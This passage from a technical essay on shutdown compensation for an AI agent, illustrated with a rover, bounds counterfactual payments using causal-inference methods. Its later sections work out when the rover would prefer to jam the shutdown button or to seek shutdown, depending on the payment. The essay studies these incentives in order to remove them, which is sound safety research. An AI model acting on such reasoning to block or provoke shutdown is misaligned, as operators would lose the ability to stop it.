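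Two sources of noise can be treated as the coordinates of a square. One set of contour lines joins points with the same reading after a press, and another joins points with the same return without a press. An exact reading places the run somewhere on one reading contour, and the payment is a weighted average of the returns along it. If the return contours can bend freely, they can wrap around the reading contour so that almost every point on it has a very high return, or so that almost every point has a very low one.

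Melnychuk and colleagues narrow the range by setting a limit, κ, on how sharply any contour may bend. A larger κ gives a wider range. Even κ = 0, which requires straight contours, leaves some uncertainty. For example, suppose returns are spread evenly from 0 to 10 and the reading is at the 70th percentile. Parallel contours give a payment of 7 if the reading and the return increase in the same direction, or 3 if they increase in opposite directions. Perpendicular contours give 5.

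They also give a formula for the full range at κ = 0, which in this case is 3 to 7. The formula seems to overlook straight contours that fan out. Let x and y be the two sources of noise, each spread evenly from 0 to 1, and suppose the reading is x and the return is 10y/(x + y). The return contours are then straight lines through one corner of the map. For a reading of 1/2, the payment is

$$\int_0^1 \frac{10y}{\tfrac12+y}\,dy = 10 - 5\ln 3 \approx 4.51$$

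The returns in this example have a mean and median of 5, so the formula gives exactly 5, with no range. A payer therefore shouldn't treat it as a guarantee.

Melnychuk and colleagues say that exact bounds are infeasible to compute for larger values of κ, so they estimate the bounds with a neural network. For a distribution with several peaks, the estimated ranges were sometimes too narrow. It is also unclear how an engineer would choose κ. Melnychuk and colleagues interpret it as a measure of how nonlinearly the hidden causes combine, but a model with curved contours can give the same counterfactuals as one with straight contours if, in each model, both branches share the same contours. The most practical use may be to try several values of κ and see how quickly the range widens.

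### What experiments could refute

Trials that compare stopped and continuing runs can't refute most of these assumptions. The Gumbel-max model satisfies stability and fits any set of transition probabilities, so these trials can't rule stability out. Ordered responses also fit any such data, because a payer can always pair the highest returns with the highest readings. Counterfactual monotonicity can't be refuted on its own either, because it holds whenever the two branches are unrelated.

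Some of the stricter assumptions are testable. If high readings follow a quarter of presses but half of continuing runs earn 10, no invertible mechanism with two noise values can produce both frequencies. If noise is added to the outcome, the press can shift the distribution but can't change its shape. A directional assumption, such as "a press never makes the panels dustier", fails if stopped rovers have dusty panels more often than continuing ones. Oberst and Sontag mention this kind of test for yes-or-no outcomes. Passing it doesn't prove the assumption, because a press could make some panels dustier while cleaning a larger number of others.

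Weather data can also be used to test the assumption, because the press can't affect the weather. If readings and returns always rise together, and high readings are exactly as common as returns of 10, then high readings and returns of 10 must also be equally common in clear weather. Suppose satellite photographs identify the runs with clear skies, and in those runs 80% of continuing rovers earn 10 but only 60% of stopped rovers give high readings. Some runs must then combine a return of 10 with a low reading, so the assumption is false.

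The best evidence would come from experiments on the mechanism. Engineers could put a rover in a test chamber, set the amount of dust on its panels, and measure its returns when it continues and its readings when it stops. Suppose a rover with clean panels earns 10 in 95% of runs and gives a high reading in 95% of shutdowns, while both figures are 5% for a rover with dusty panels. Then at least 90% of runs with clean panels must combine a return of 10 with a high reading. If half the rovers in the field have clean panels when the operators press the button, at least 45% of all runs have this combination. The payment after a high reading is then between 9.2 and 10, with no assumption about the remaining noise. These bounds do assume that the chamber reproduces field conditions and that engineers have found the hidden cause that matters most.

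## Bounds over a sequence of steps

The bounds so far treat everything that happens after a press as a single record, and everything the rover missed as a single return. For a long run, any particular record of, say, fifty meter readings is so rare that these bounds are almost useless, even if engineers know exactly how the rover's situation changes from one hour to the next. Lally and colleagues, who proposed counterfactual monotonicity, use that knowledge to bound what would have happened at each step, and then combine the steps.

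The setting is a Markov decision process, a model in which the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. The question is how a patient or a robot would have fared if someone had chosen different actions. For shutdown, the observed branch is the rover's run after someone presses the shutdown button. The alternative is its run under its normal policy, the rule it uses to choose actions when nobody has stopped it.

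### Bounds for one step

At each step, the noise selects a response function, which specifies the state that would follow every combination of state and action. A grid of 16 squares with four possible moves has 64 such combinations, each with up to 16 possible next squares, so there are up to 16⁶⁴ response functions, or about 10⁷⁷. No computer can solve a linear program with that many unknowns. Lally and colleagues proved that this is unnecessary because the bounds for one combination depend only on its own probabilities and those of the combination that actually occurred. A short formula therefore gives the bounds for each combination separately.

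The formula is simplest when the two branches share no next states, which is the usual case after a shutdown. Let p be the probability of the step that occurred, such as a high reading from a stopped rover. Let p′ be the ordinary probability of some step in the continuing branch. Given what occurred, the probability P̃ that the continuing rover would have taken that step satisfies

$$\max\left(0,\ \frac{p'-(1-p)}{p}\right)\ \le\ \tilde P\ \le\ \min\left(1,\ \frac{p'}{p}\right)$$

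As with the cat and dog owners, the noise settings behind the two steps overlap by at most the smaller of p and p′. If p + p′ is more than 1, they overlap by at least p + p′ − 1. Dividing these bounds by p gives the formula.

Suppose a stopped rover gives a high reading with probability 0.8, and a working rover would complete an hour's survey with probability 0.6. After a high reading, the probability that a working rover would have completed the survey is between (0.6 − 0.2)/0.8 = 0.5 and 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. A low reading has a probability of only 0.2, so the bounds after one are 0 and 1, and the data don't narrow the range at all.

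For an observed step with probability p ≥ 1/2, the range is at most (1 − p)/p wide, which is 0.25 when p = 0.8 and about 0.05 when p = 0.95. The bounds are therefore narrow when the steps in the shutdown record were predictable. As before, stability and monotonicity do not change the bounds when the branches share no states.

### Working backwards from the end

Lally and colleagues collect these ranges into an interval counterfactual decision process. It has the same states, actions and rewards as the original process, but each transition has a range of probabilities instead of a single value. The ranges change from step to step, because each depends on what happened at that point in the observed run.

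To find the lowest payment, a computer works backwards:

1. Give each state at the end of the run the return it is worth.
2. Go back one step. For each state, take the action that the normal policy would choose and look up the ranges for the next states.
3. Give every next state its smallest allowed probability. Then hand out the remaining probability, starting with the least valuable state and filling each one to its limit.
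4. Average the values of the next states with these probabilities and add any reward for the step itself.
5. Repeat until the moment of the press.

In symbols, with R for the reward and π for the normal policy, each step back computes

$$V^{\min}_t(s) = R(s,\pi(s)) + \min_{\tilde P_t}\sum_{s'} \tilde P_t(s'\mid s,\pi(s))\,V^{\min}_{t+1}(s')$$

This is pessimistic value iteration. The optimistic version, which gives the highest payment, starts with the most valuable state in the third step.

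Suppose the rover earns 10 if its survey succeeds in two consecutive hours and 2 otherwise, and that both readings after the press were high. At worst, a rover that had succeeded in the first hour would have had a 0.5 chance of succeeding in the second, which is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6. One hour earlier, the worst value is 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 2 = 4. The corresponding best values are 8 and 6.5. The payment is therefore between 4 and 6.5, compared with average compensation of 4.88. These bounds correspond to a probability of succeeding twice between 0.25 and 0.5625, and average compensation corresponds to a probability of 0.36.

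Treating the two readings as a single record, which has probability 0.64, would give a wider range of 0 to 0.5625 under the single-outcome formula. The lower limit rises to 0.25 in the step-by-step version because a Markov decision process has independent noise at every step. Noise that produced a high reading in the first hour can't also have ruined the survey in the second. This assumption fails if dust stays on the panels for several hours, unless the state includes the dust.

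How quickly the uncertainty grows depends on what the rover is paid for. With ten high readings, the probability of ten successes could be anywhere from 0.001 to 0.056, compared with an ordinary value of 0.006. The range is relatively wide because the errors multiply. If the rover instead earned one unit for each success, the errors would only add up, and its expected payment would be between 5 and 7.5 units, compared with an ordinary value of 6.

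A payer has to change one part of the published method by holding the policy fixed. Lally and colleagues search for the policy with the best worst case, because they want to know what somebody should have done, and this search uses hindsight. Suppose one of two sites is worth 10 and the other 2, each is equally likely to be the rich one, and the rover's normal policy is to drive to the northern site. After a press, a satellite photograph shows which site is rich. A computer that picks the best policy in light of the photograph will always send the imaginary rover to the rich site and set the payment at 10. The real rover would have driven north and averaged 6, so it would gain from being shut down.

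### Tests in simulated environments

Lally and colleagues tested the method in four environments. The first is a grid of 16 squares, where an agent walks from one corner to a goal in the opposite corner and tries to avoid a dangerous square. The grid has a predictable version, in which the agent moves in its chosen direction with probability 0.9, and a noisy version, in which that probability is 0.4. The other environments are a frozen lake with holes, a simulation of sepsis patients with eight treatment combinations, and two aircraft on a possible collision course.

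One experiment measured the width of the ranges for 20 observed paths in each environment, leaving out transitions that the bounds ruled out entirely. Another drew 100 paths from an agent that acted at random. For each path, it computed a robust policy from the ranges and another from the Gumbel-max model, then scored both under the least favourable probabilities the ranges allow.

| Environment | Mean width, no assumptions | Mean width, stability and monotonicity | Worst case, robust policy | Worst case, Gumbel-max policy |
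|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable grid | 0.100 | 0.082 | 346 | 304 |
| Noisy grid | 0.646 | 0.552 | −81 | −230 |
| Sepsis | 0.140 | 0.138 | 1,660 | −85 |
| Frozen lake | 0.359 | 0.307 | 37 | 3 |
| Aircraft | 0.190 | 0.180 | −99 | −221 |

The widths roughly match the formula. In the predictable grid, most observed moves have a probability of 0.9, which limits the width to 0.11. In the noisy grid, even the intended move has a probability of only 0.4, and the formula without assumptions gives bounds of 0 to 1 for another move that is just as likely. Most of the narrowing in the second column comes from monotonicity. With stability alone, the mean width is 0.098 in the predictable grid and 0.638 in the noisy one.

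The column without assumptions is the one that applies to shutdown. Dropping the assumptions did little harm to the robust policies. On a fresh set of 100 paths, the average worst case fell from 345 to 332 in the predictable grid and from 1,640 to 1,630 for sepsis. The largest relative drop was in the aircraft environment, from −104 to −187.

The robust policies were bound to win the comparison in the last two columns because they were built to maximise that score, so the size of the gap is more informative. In the sepsis simulation, the worst-case reward was 1,660 for the robust policy and slightly negative for the policy that relied on one causal model, although results varied a great deal between paths. The Gumbel-max policy sometimes had a higher average reward, as on a sepsis path with a catastrophic outcome, where both policies had to depart from what the doctors had done.

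These tests don't measure how badly a Gumbel-max payment would do after a shutdown, because that payment is the ordinary average. They do show that the calculation is practical. Building the ranges was 4 to 251 times faster than building the Gumbel-max version, which requires random sampling.

### Transition probabilities estimated from data

All of these results assume that engineers know the transition probabilities exactly. Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti dropped that assumption in an October 2026 follow-up, *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*. They start with a confidence interval for each transition probability and find the widest counterfactual range that probabilities within those intervals allow.

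For branches with no shared states, the new formula is the old one with the least favourable estimates put in. Write p_low for the lowest plausible probability of the observed step, and p′_low and p′_high for the limits on the other step. Then

$$\max\left(0,\ \frac{p'_{\text{low}}-(1-p_{\text{low}})}{p_{\text{low}}}\right)\ \le\ \tilde P\ \le\ \min\left(1,\ \frac{p'_{\text{high}}}{p_{\text{low}}}\right)$$

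Both ends use the lowest estimate for the observed step, because a rarer record always leaves more room for different pairings.

Suppose the data place the probability of a high reading between 0.75 and 0.85, and the probability of a successful survey between 0.55 and 0.65. The probability that the survey would have succeeded after a high reading is then between 0.4 and 0.87, compared with 0.5 to 0.75 when the two probabilities are exactly 0.8 and 0.6. Over two hours with two high readings, the bounds on the payment widen from 4 and 6.5 to 3.28 and 8.01. An error of five percentage points in each estimate nearly doubles the distance between the bounds.

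Lally and colleagues calculate the confidence intervals by counting how often each transition occurs and applying the Clopper-Pearson method, a standard way to turn such counts into cautious limits. They divide the permitted chance of error among all the uncertain transitions, so a process with many states needs wider intervals or more data. With an overall confidence of 90%, there is at least a 90% chance that every interval contains the true value, and they proved that the same confidence carries over to the counterfactual ranges. The method also assumes that engineers know which transitions are possible, so the guarantee would not cover a rover that could fail in a way nobody had thought of.

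A test on the predictable grid used paths produced by a worse policy to estimate what a good policy would earn. The true value was 333. For each of 100 observed paths, the method bounded what the good policy would have earned, and these bounds were then averaged. The test was run first with exact transition probabilities and then with probabilities estimated from simulated paths.

| Source of the transition probabilities | Average lower bound | Average upper bound | Gap |
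|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated from 10,000 paths | 183 | 398 | 215 |
| Estimated from 100,000 paths | 228 | 392 | 164 |
| Estimated from 1,000,000 paths | 241 | 389 | 148 |
| Exact | 249 | 387 | 138 |

The true value must lie between the average lower and upper bounds, for the same reason that trajectory-level payments average out to average compensation. Using a hundred times as many paths removed 67 of the 77 points of the gap that came from estimation error. The other 138 points come from the unknown pairing, and more trials of the same kind won't reduce them. The range for a single path can be quite different, since the lower bound had a standard deviation of 118 across paths even with exact probabilities.

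Estimation error did little harm to the robust policies. With 100,000 paths, their average worst case in the predictable grid was 283, the same as for policies based on exact probabilities. Policies that combined the same estimates with the Gumbel-max model averaged 227. In the frozen lake, the figures were 34.6 for the robust policies, 34.7 with exact probabilities and −4.8 for Gumbel-max. In these environments, choosing the wrong causal model was a much bigger risk than estimation error.

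### Steps that don't fit together

The October 2026 ranges can be wider than the data justify. As Lally and colleagues explain, the method bounds each transition separately, so the worst case for a whole run may combine probabilities from different causal models, or from different estimates of the same transition. No single model would then produce that worst case.

For example, suppose each of the rover's hourly surveys would succeed with a known probability of 0.4, and the data place the probability of a high reading between 0.4 and 0.6. The meter reads high in the first hour and low in the second. The problem is to find the highest possible probability that both surveys would have succeeded.

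For the first hour, the upper limit is 0.4/0.4 = 1, which requires high readings to have a probability of 0.4. The limit for the second hour is also 0.4/0.4 = 1, but it requires low readings to have a probability of 0.4, which means high readings have a probability of 0.6. The method multiplies the two limits and gets 1. If the meter has the same probabilities in both hours, the product can be at most 1 × 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67.

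The maximum of 0.67 still depends on the pairing changing between the two hours, with successful surveys going with high readings in the first hour and low readings in the second. If the same pairing must hold in both hours, the maximum falls to about 0.17, barely above the ordinary probability of 0.16.

In their earlier work, Lally and colleagues proved that every process inside the ranges is valid. The two statements are compatible because the earlier theorem is about exact transition probabilities, which removes the first kind of mixing, and its proof constructs a separate causal model for each step, which permits the second. Whether it is reasonable to use separate models depends on the machine. If a meter works the same way every hour, it presumably also relates to survey conditions the same way every hour.

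Haugh and Singal (2022), in *Counterfactual Analysis in Dynamic Latent-State Models*, require one pairing for all periods, which they call time invariance. This can matter a great deal for shutdown payments. In the earlier example with exact probabilities, readings are high in 80% of hours and surveys succeed in 60%. Suppose the rover earns one unit for each success, and the record after a press has eight high readings and two low ones. If the pairing can change every hour, the payment is between 8 × 0.5 + 2 × 0 = 4 and 8 × 0.75 + 2 × 1 = 8.

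Now suppose the pairing stays the same. Let x be the probability that a survey would have succeeded in an hour with a high reading, and y the same for a low reading. The data require that

$$0.8x + 0.2y = 0.6$$

The payment is 8x + 2y, ten times the left-hand side, so it is exactly 6 for any pairing. With nine high readings and one low one, it would be between 5.5 and 6.75 instead of between 4.5 and 7.75.

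Over a long run, each reading tends to occur roughly in proportion to its probability, so the payment per hour gets close to the average and the pairing matters less and less. This is the averaging identity applied to the hours of one run instead of to many runs. It relies on each hour being an independent draw that doesn't affect later hours. If an early failure could strand the rover, the order of the readings would matter and the effect of the pairing would no longer cancel out.

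Time invariance makes the calculation harder because the pairing chosen at one step constrains every other step. Working backwards one step at a time no longer finds the exact bounds. Lally and colleagues accept the wider bounds because they are still valid and quick to compute.

### Hidden states

The step-by-step method also assumes that the observer knows the state at each step, but often nobody does. Dust may cover a rover's panels for days without anyone seeing it, affecting both the rover's readings and surveys. Haugh and Singal developed their method for cases like this, using an imagined lawsuit over breast cancer as their example.

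An insurer wrongly refuses to pay for a woman's mammograms, and she later dies of breast cancer. The court wants to know the probability that she would have survived if the insurer had paid. Her true condition in each six-month period is hidden, and the test results give only imperfect evidence about it. The condition is one of seven states, including healthy, undiagnosed cancer at an early or invasive stage, and cancer under treatment at either stage. Haugh and Singal took the probabilities of moving between the states, and of each test result, from medical statistics and earlier research.

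The method first draws 100 possible histories of the disease, with probabilities that depend on the woman's test results and death. It then searches all the pairings that fit the known probabilities for those that make her chance of survival, averaged over the 100 histories, as high or as low as possible. The chances at successive steps multiply, so the objective is a polynomial and the search is much harder than a linear program.

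Haugh and Singal compared two patients who each had a negative test at the start, followed by a period without screening. The first died without a diagnosis. Her probability of survival with screening was always above 0.85, and the gap between the bounds was about 10 percentage points. The bounds were 0.873 and 0.989 for a history of five periods, and 0.888 and 0.990 for ten periods, or five years. Assuming stability reduced the gap to about 5 points. The gap fell to about 1 point under pathwise monotonicity, the assumption that better care never makes a patient's outcome worse.

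The second patient's screening resumed just before the end. Doctors found invasive cancer and began treatment, but she died in the next period. For her, the lower bounds were close to 0 and the range was wide unless the researchers added assumptions.

The formula for a single step explains most of the difference. In the model, a patient with undiagnosed invasive cancer has a 15.5% chance of dying within six months, compared with 1.1% for a patient under treatment. The first patient's death was therefore fairly common. If she had been under treatment in that last period, her chance of dying in it would have been at most 0.0113/0.1554, or about 7%. The second patient died despite treatment, which was rare. If her treatment had begun earlier, her chance of dying in that period could have been anything from 0 to 1, since she might have had an unusually aggressive cancer that would have killed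 her anyway.

A calculation that ignored the patients' records put the probability of survival close to 1, because few women die of breast cancer in any five-year period. Haugh and Singal note that this figure can fall outside the bounds. For a single record with no known common causes, the ordinary average is always inside them. The difference arises because the medical statistics show how the hidden disease affects what happens with and without screening, so the record gives information about the alternative.

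The same thing can happen with a rover if engineers have measured the effects of dust in a test chamber, as described earlier. Suppose half of all rovers have clean panels at the time of a press, and each rover would earn either 10 or 2. With clean panels, a rover would earn 10 with probability 0.9, and its meter reads high with probability 0.8. With dusty panels, these probabilities are 0.1 and 0.2. Overall, half of rovers would earn 10 and half give high readings, as in the original example, where a high reading was compatible with any payment from 2 to 10.

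After a high reading, the panels are clean with probability 0.8. For a clean rover, the formula gives a probability of earning 10 between (0.9 − 0.2)/0.8 = 0.875 and 1. For a dusty one, the probability is between 0 and 0.5. Weighting these bounds by 0.8 and 0.2 gives an overall probability between 0.7 and 0.9, so the payment is between 7.6 and 9.2. Average compensation is still 6, which is too low for this run under every compatible model.

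A more detailed record can widen the range. Suppose the meter takes three readings with independent errors, and all three are high. The probability that the panels are clean is then 98%. But three high readings occur in only about half of shutdowns with clean panels, so the payment is between 8.3 and 10, a slightly wider range than after one reading. To narrow it, engineers would need evidence that the meter's errors are unrelated to what the rover would have earned. The payment would then be about 9.1.

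Hidden states also make the bounds much harder to compute. The cancer problem could have more than 10⁴¹ unknowns when written out in full. Haugh and Singal reduced this to 16,124 by removing impossible combinations, such as a positive biopsy in a healthy patient. Solving the reduced problem for ten periods took about two hours, and the computer ran out of memory at eleven.

To handle longer histories, they rewrote the problem and checked the pairings only two at a time. This can let in impossible combinations. For example, the check could accept three coins where the first always matches the second, the second always matches the third, and the first never matches the third. The resulting bounds are still valid but may be too wide. In the cancer model, the upper bound for ten periods rose only from 0.9899 to 0.9904, and the lower bound didn't change. With both shortcuts, a history of 100 periods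 took about three hours to compute.

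## When the average itself is uncertain

All the bounds so far assume that the distribution of continuation returns is known. Operators estimate it from runs in which nobody pressed the button, and those runs are a fair sample only if the decision to press was unrelated to how the run would have gone. But people usually press the button for a reason. If operators stopped rovers because of unrecorded storms, the runs that continued took place mostly in good weather, and their average return is higher than the average would be if every run had continued. The storms are an unrecorded confounder, a cause of both the press and the return.

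### Bounds without assumptions

Suppose operators stopped 20% of past runs, the other 80% averaged 8, and no run can earn less than 0 or more than 10. Let s be the average the stopped runs would have earned. Then

$$E[G\mid h] = 0.8\times 8 + 0.2\,s = 6.4 + 0.2\,s$$

The records contain no information about s, which could be anything from 0 to 10, so the average over all runs lies between 6.4 and 8.4. The economist Charles Manski and the epidemiologist James Robins derived bounds of this kind around 1990. *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences* (Manski 1992) points out that the width of the range is the share of missing outcomes times the difference between the largest and smallest possible outcomes, here 0.2 × 10 = 2.

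The naive figure of 8 is always inside the range, because the stopped runs might have been just like the others. It is therefore impossible to prove from the records that the presses were confounded, however badly they were. The bounds also require limits on the return. If a stopped run could have earned any amount, the average could be anything, even if operators stopped only one run in a hundred. The median can be bounded without such limits. With 20% of runs missing, Manski's formula puts it between the 37.5th and 62.5th percentiles of the continuing runs. But an expected utility maximiser responds to the mean, so a payer can't use the median to work out what to pay.

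### Paying for presses that have a reason

If future presses are unrelated to the return, the average over all runs is the right payment. If operators keep stopping rovers for reasons they don't record, the rover's incentives also depend on s.

Suppose the payment is c and the rover can't see what the operators see. Leaving the button alone is worth 6.4 + 0.2c, and jamming it is worth 6.4 + 0.2s, so the rover prefers jamming if c is below s. Getting itself stopped in every run is worth c, which beats leaving the button alone if c is above 8. When the operators stop runs that were going badly, s is below 8, and any payment between s and 8 removes both motives. But suppose the operators stop rovers on soft ground because they look likely to get stuck there, and soft ground also has the best survey sites. If s is 9, no flat payment removes both motives, because any payment below 9 gives the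 rover a reason to jam the button and any payment above 8 gives it a reason to seek shutdown.

A payment between s and 8 can still distort the rover's normal work. Suppose a safe route always earns 7. A risky route earns 8 in four runs out of five and would earn 0 in the fifth, but the operators see the trouble coming and press the button. Without the button, the risky route is worth 6.4 on average. If each press pays 8, the route is worth 8, and if each press pays the all-run average of 6.4, the route is worth 6.4 + 0.2 × 6.4 = 7.68. The rover takes the risky route in both cases, because the compensation insures it against the bad run at no charge. Only a payment below 3 makes the safe route worth more. The formula that Soares and colleagues proposed would pay 8 here, since it uses the expected return given that no press occurs.

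Paying s itself removes the insurance, and trajectory-level payments also average to s when presses are confounded. But without further assumptions, s could be anything from 0 to 10.

### When a press can come at any step

The range gets much wider if operators can press the button at several points in a run. Suppose a run lasts ten hours, and at the start of each hour the operators stop 20% of the rovers still working. Then 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, of runs reach the end. If those runs average 8, the average across all runs if the operators stopped no rovers could be anything from 0.86 to 9.79.

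Hourly records narrow the range a little, because they show what stopped runs earned before the press. If a rover can earn from 0 to 1 each hour and working rovers average 0.8 in every hour, the range is 2.86 to 9.29. The range is narrower for a rover that operators stop late. At the start of the last hour, only that hour's return is uncertain, and its average is between 0.64 and 0.84.

A hidden reason that persists through the run is especially misleading. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2020) shows this with a hidden coin toss that influences every decision in a sequence. Suppose the coin toss sets the weather, which stays good or bad for the whole run, and a rover that continues earns 10 in good weather and 2 in bad. The decisions don't affect the return, so the true average is 6. At each step, the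 operators let the rover continue with probability 0.59 in good weather and 0.41 in bad. This modest difference makes the odds of continuing twice as high in good weather.

After one decision, 59% of the remaining runs have good weather, and the average across all remaining runs is 6.7. After ten decisions, the good runs outnumber the bad ones by 2⁵ = 32 to 1, and the average is about 9.8. The error is smaller when presses are rare. If the operators stop 10% of rovers in good weather and 18% in bad, again a factor of two in the odds, the runs that survive ten decisions average 7.8. That is still far too much for a payer who needs to pay 6, and more records of the same kind won't correct the error.

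### Schedules that operators override

One way to narrow the range is to schedule randomly chosen rovers to stop, while letting operators override the schedule if they see danger. Medical trials have the same structure when patients don't always take the treatment assigned to them. Balke and Pearl derived bounds for such trials with the response-function program described earlier. The random assignment is an instrument, meaning that it influences who gets treated and affects the outcome in no other way. For the rover, the schedule is the instrument, the actual shutdown is the treatment and the return is the outcome.

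Suppose returns are 10 or 2 and the records look like this:

| Schedule | Continued and earned 10 | Continued and earned 2 | Stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Stop | 15% | 5% | 80% |

The rovers in the first row are a random sample of all rovers. At least 60% of all rovers would therefore earn 10 if nobody stopped them, and at least 30% would earn 2. The average return is between 6.8 and 7.6.

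Balke and Pearl's full formula also uses the outcomes of treated patients. For a rover, the closest equivalent is what it records after a shutdown, such as a high or low charge reading. These readings narrow the range only if one of them turns up after shutdowns more often among rovers scheduled to continue than among those scheduled to stop. That would mean operators often did the opposite of what the schedule said. Otherwise the simple range above is sharp, and its width depends only on how many rovers the operators stopped against the schedule, not on how many they left running when due to stop.

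The clinical part of Balke and Pearl's paper contains formulas but no patient data, so the numbers here come from their invented antacid lawsuit. In that example, 50% of people who took the antacid developed ulcers, compared with 26% of people who didn't. But the bounds show that the antacid reduces ulcers overall. Between 67% and 68% of people would develop an ulcer if nobody took it, and between 45% and 52% would if everybody did, a reduction of 15 to 23 percentage points.

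The first of these ranges is very narrow, even though many people in both groups took the antacid, because the hidden outcomes belong to different kinds of people in each group. Operators could in principle use the same effect. Suppose they stop every rover in bad weather in a random half of runs, and every rover in good weather in the other half. The first half shows that 50% of rovers would earn 10, and the second shows that 50% would earn 2. The average is then exactly 6, although the operators stopped half the rovers in each group.

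The method works for returns of any size. Manski computes the no-assumption bounds separately for each value of the instrument and keeps only the values that fall in every range. Suppose each rover is randomly assigned to a lenient or a cautious operator. The lenient operator stops 10% of the rovers and the rest return 7 on average, which gives a range of 6.3 to 7.3 for the average. The cautious operator stops 30% and the rest return 9.5 on average, which gives a range of 6.65 to 9.65. Only averages from 6.65 to 7.3 fall in both ranges.

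All this fails if the schedule affects the return directly. For example, a rover that could read the schedule might hurry its work before an expected stop. Drug trials handle the equivalent problem with a placebo. Here, the operators would have to keep the schedule from the rover.

Ranges from real trials can be wide. Zhang and colleagues took data from a large randomised trial of stroke treatments, filtered them to imitate hidden reasons for treatment, and estimated the average outcome, on a scale from 0 to 3, if every patient received aspirin alone. The true value was 1.34. Their method gave a range of 0.44 to 2.32, and Manski's bounds gave 0.31 to 2.87. Zhang and Bareinboim's *Bounding Causal Effects on Continuous Outcome* extends the approach to continuous outcomes, which Balke and Pearl's program can't handle.

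### Limiting the hidden reason

Another option is to keep the old records and assume that the hidden reason had only a limited influence on the presses. The marginal sensitivity model assumes that knowing the hidden reason multiplies or divides the odds of a press, given the recorded history alone, by at most Γ. If Γ = 1, there is no confounding.

By Bayes' rule, the same factor limits how far stopped runs can differ from continuing ones. For any hidden condition u,

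$$\frac{P(u\mid \text{stopped})}{P(u\mid \text{continued})}=\frac{\text{odds of a press given } u}{\text{overall odds of a press}}$$

so any condition, including what the run would have earned, is at most Γ times as common among stopped runs as among continuing ones, and at least 1/Γ times as common.

Suppose again that operators stopped 20% of runs. Of the runs that continued, three quarters earned 10 and a quarter earned 2, for an average of 8.

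| Γ | Share of stopped runs that would earn 2 | Average of the stopped runs, s | Average of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 8 | 8 |
| 2 | 12.5% to 50% | 6 to 9 | 7.6 to 8.2 |
| 3 | 8.3% to 75% | 4 to 9.33 | 7.2 to 8.27 |
| 4 | 6.25% to 81.25% | 3.5 to 9.5 | 7.1 to 8.3 |

Rosenbaum's older model compares the odds of a press under any two hidden conditions. With the same limit of 2, it gives a slightly narrower range of 7.76 to 8.17.

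Γ can't be estimated from the data. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) leaves the choice to policymakers' prior beliefs, and Namkoong and colleagues suggest consulting the people who made the decisions. It may be easier to ask how large Γ would have to be to change a conclusion. In the example, Γ would have to be above 6 for the average to fall below 7. Operators may have a view on whether their unrecorded reasons ever changed the odds of a press by more than a factor of six.

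A more serious weakness for shutdown is that the model assumes every kind of run that operators stopped also continued some of the time. If they always stop a rover that is heading for a cliff, no such run appears among the continuing ones, and no finite Γ describes what they did. In the example, even a huge Γ never brings the average below 6.8, although the true lower limit is 6.4. *Robust Sensitivity Analysis via Augmented Percentile Bootstrap* (2025) modifies the model to allow for some cases in which treatment was certain. Suppose that up to a quarter of the stopped runs were certain to be stopped and could have earned anything from 0 to 10, while the rest obey Γ = 2. The stopped runs would then have averaged between 4.5 and 9.25, and the range for all runs widens from 7.6–8.2 to 7.3–8.25. The modified model seems to describe a shutdown button better, because the button is meant for cases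 of clear danger.

Over many steps, the result depends on whether the hidden condition persists. *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Kallus and Zhou, 2020) derives sharp bounds for processes that run indefinitely, but only if past actions don't influence the hidden condition. That includes a passing cloud but not dust stirred up by driving. Suppose the hidden condition is drawn afresh each hour and affects only that hour's return of 0 or 1. Operators stop 20% of rovers each hour, and working rovers average 0.8. With Γ = 2, the true hourly average is between 0.76 and 0.82, so the average total return over ten hours is between 7.6 and 8.2. The hourly errors only add up, whereas errors from weather that lasts for the whole run multiply.

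*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* presents this kind of calculation as ordinary backward induction with a penalty for the worst case at each step. The penalty comes from giving the lowest returns as much weight as Γ allows. For a single press, the lowest possible average of the stopped runs is

$$s_{\min}=\frac{1}{\Gamma}\,\mu+\Big(1-\frac1\Gamma\Big)\,L$$

where μ is the average of the continuing runs and L is the average of the lowest 1/(Γ + 1) of them. In the example with Γ = 2, the lowest third of returns averages 4, so s is at least ½ × 8 + ½ × 4 = 6, as in the table.

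Namkoong and colleagues instead assume that only one decision is confounded. In their simulation of sepsis care, doctors use unrecorded information when they first decide whether to give antibiotics, then follow standard protocols based on recorded measurements. The true Γ was 5. Their bounds could still distinguish a policy that starts with antibiotics from one that doesn't until Γ reached 5.6, while a simpler bound failed at 1.75. Shutdown operators could meet this assumption by using their own judgement only once, before the rover sets out, and after that pressing the button only under written rules based on logged data.

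*Sensitivity analysis for incremental effects* (2026) derives sharp bounds under the marginal sensitivity model for policies that shift the odds of treatment at each step. Applied to shutdown, this would estimate what happens if operators press the button somewhat less often, but compensation depends on what happens if they don't press it at all.

### Presses decided by chance

If chance alone decides the presses, stopped and continuing runs have the same distribution of hidden conditions, so s equals the average of the continuing runs and E[G | h] = E[G | h, no press]. Enough trials will determine this average as precisely as the payer likes, but they give no information about how readings are paired with returns. Kallus and Zhou recommend using sensitivity bounds to decide whether such a trial is worth running, not to replace it.

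The quantum trigger that Armstrong recommended in 2010, or the fallback of a coin toss in a chaotic environment, would decide presses in this way. Armstrong wanted it for the sake of the agent's reasoning and didn't discuss estimating returns from records. But because the trigger is independent of everything before it, the continuing runs would be a fair sample, which would also solve the payer's estimation problem.

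A fully random button would make a poor shutdown button, since it stops safe and dangerous rovers equally often. Operators can instead keep control of the button and randomise a small part of the process. Suppose each press is a request to stop a rover, and the system refuses 5% of requests at random. In 1,000 runs, the operators ask to stop 200 rovers, and 10 of them continue. If those 10 have an average return of 3, the estimate of s is 3, and the average over all runs is 6.4 + 0.2 × 3 = 7. If returns have a standard deviation of 4, the standard error is about 1.3 for s and 0.25 for the overall average.

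The drawback is that ten rovers keep going after someone has judged them dangerous. That may be acceptable for a rover on a test range but not for a system that could do serious harm. If operators can veto the draw in the worst cases, the average becomes uncertain again, but only by the share of runs they veto times the range of possible returns. Vetoing two of the ten, which represent 4% of all runs, leaves an uncertainty of 0.4 in the overall average, compared with 2 without any randomisation.

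## Point estimate, worst case or bounded payment

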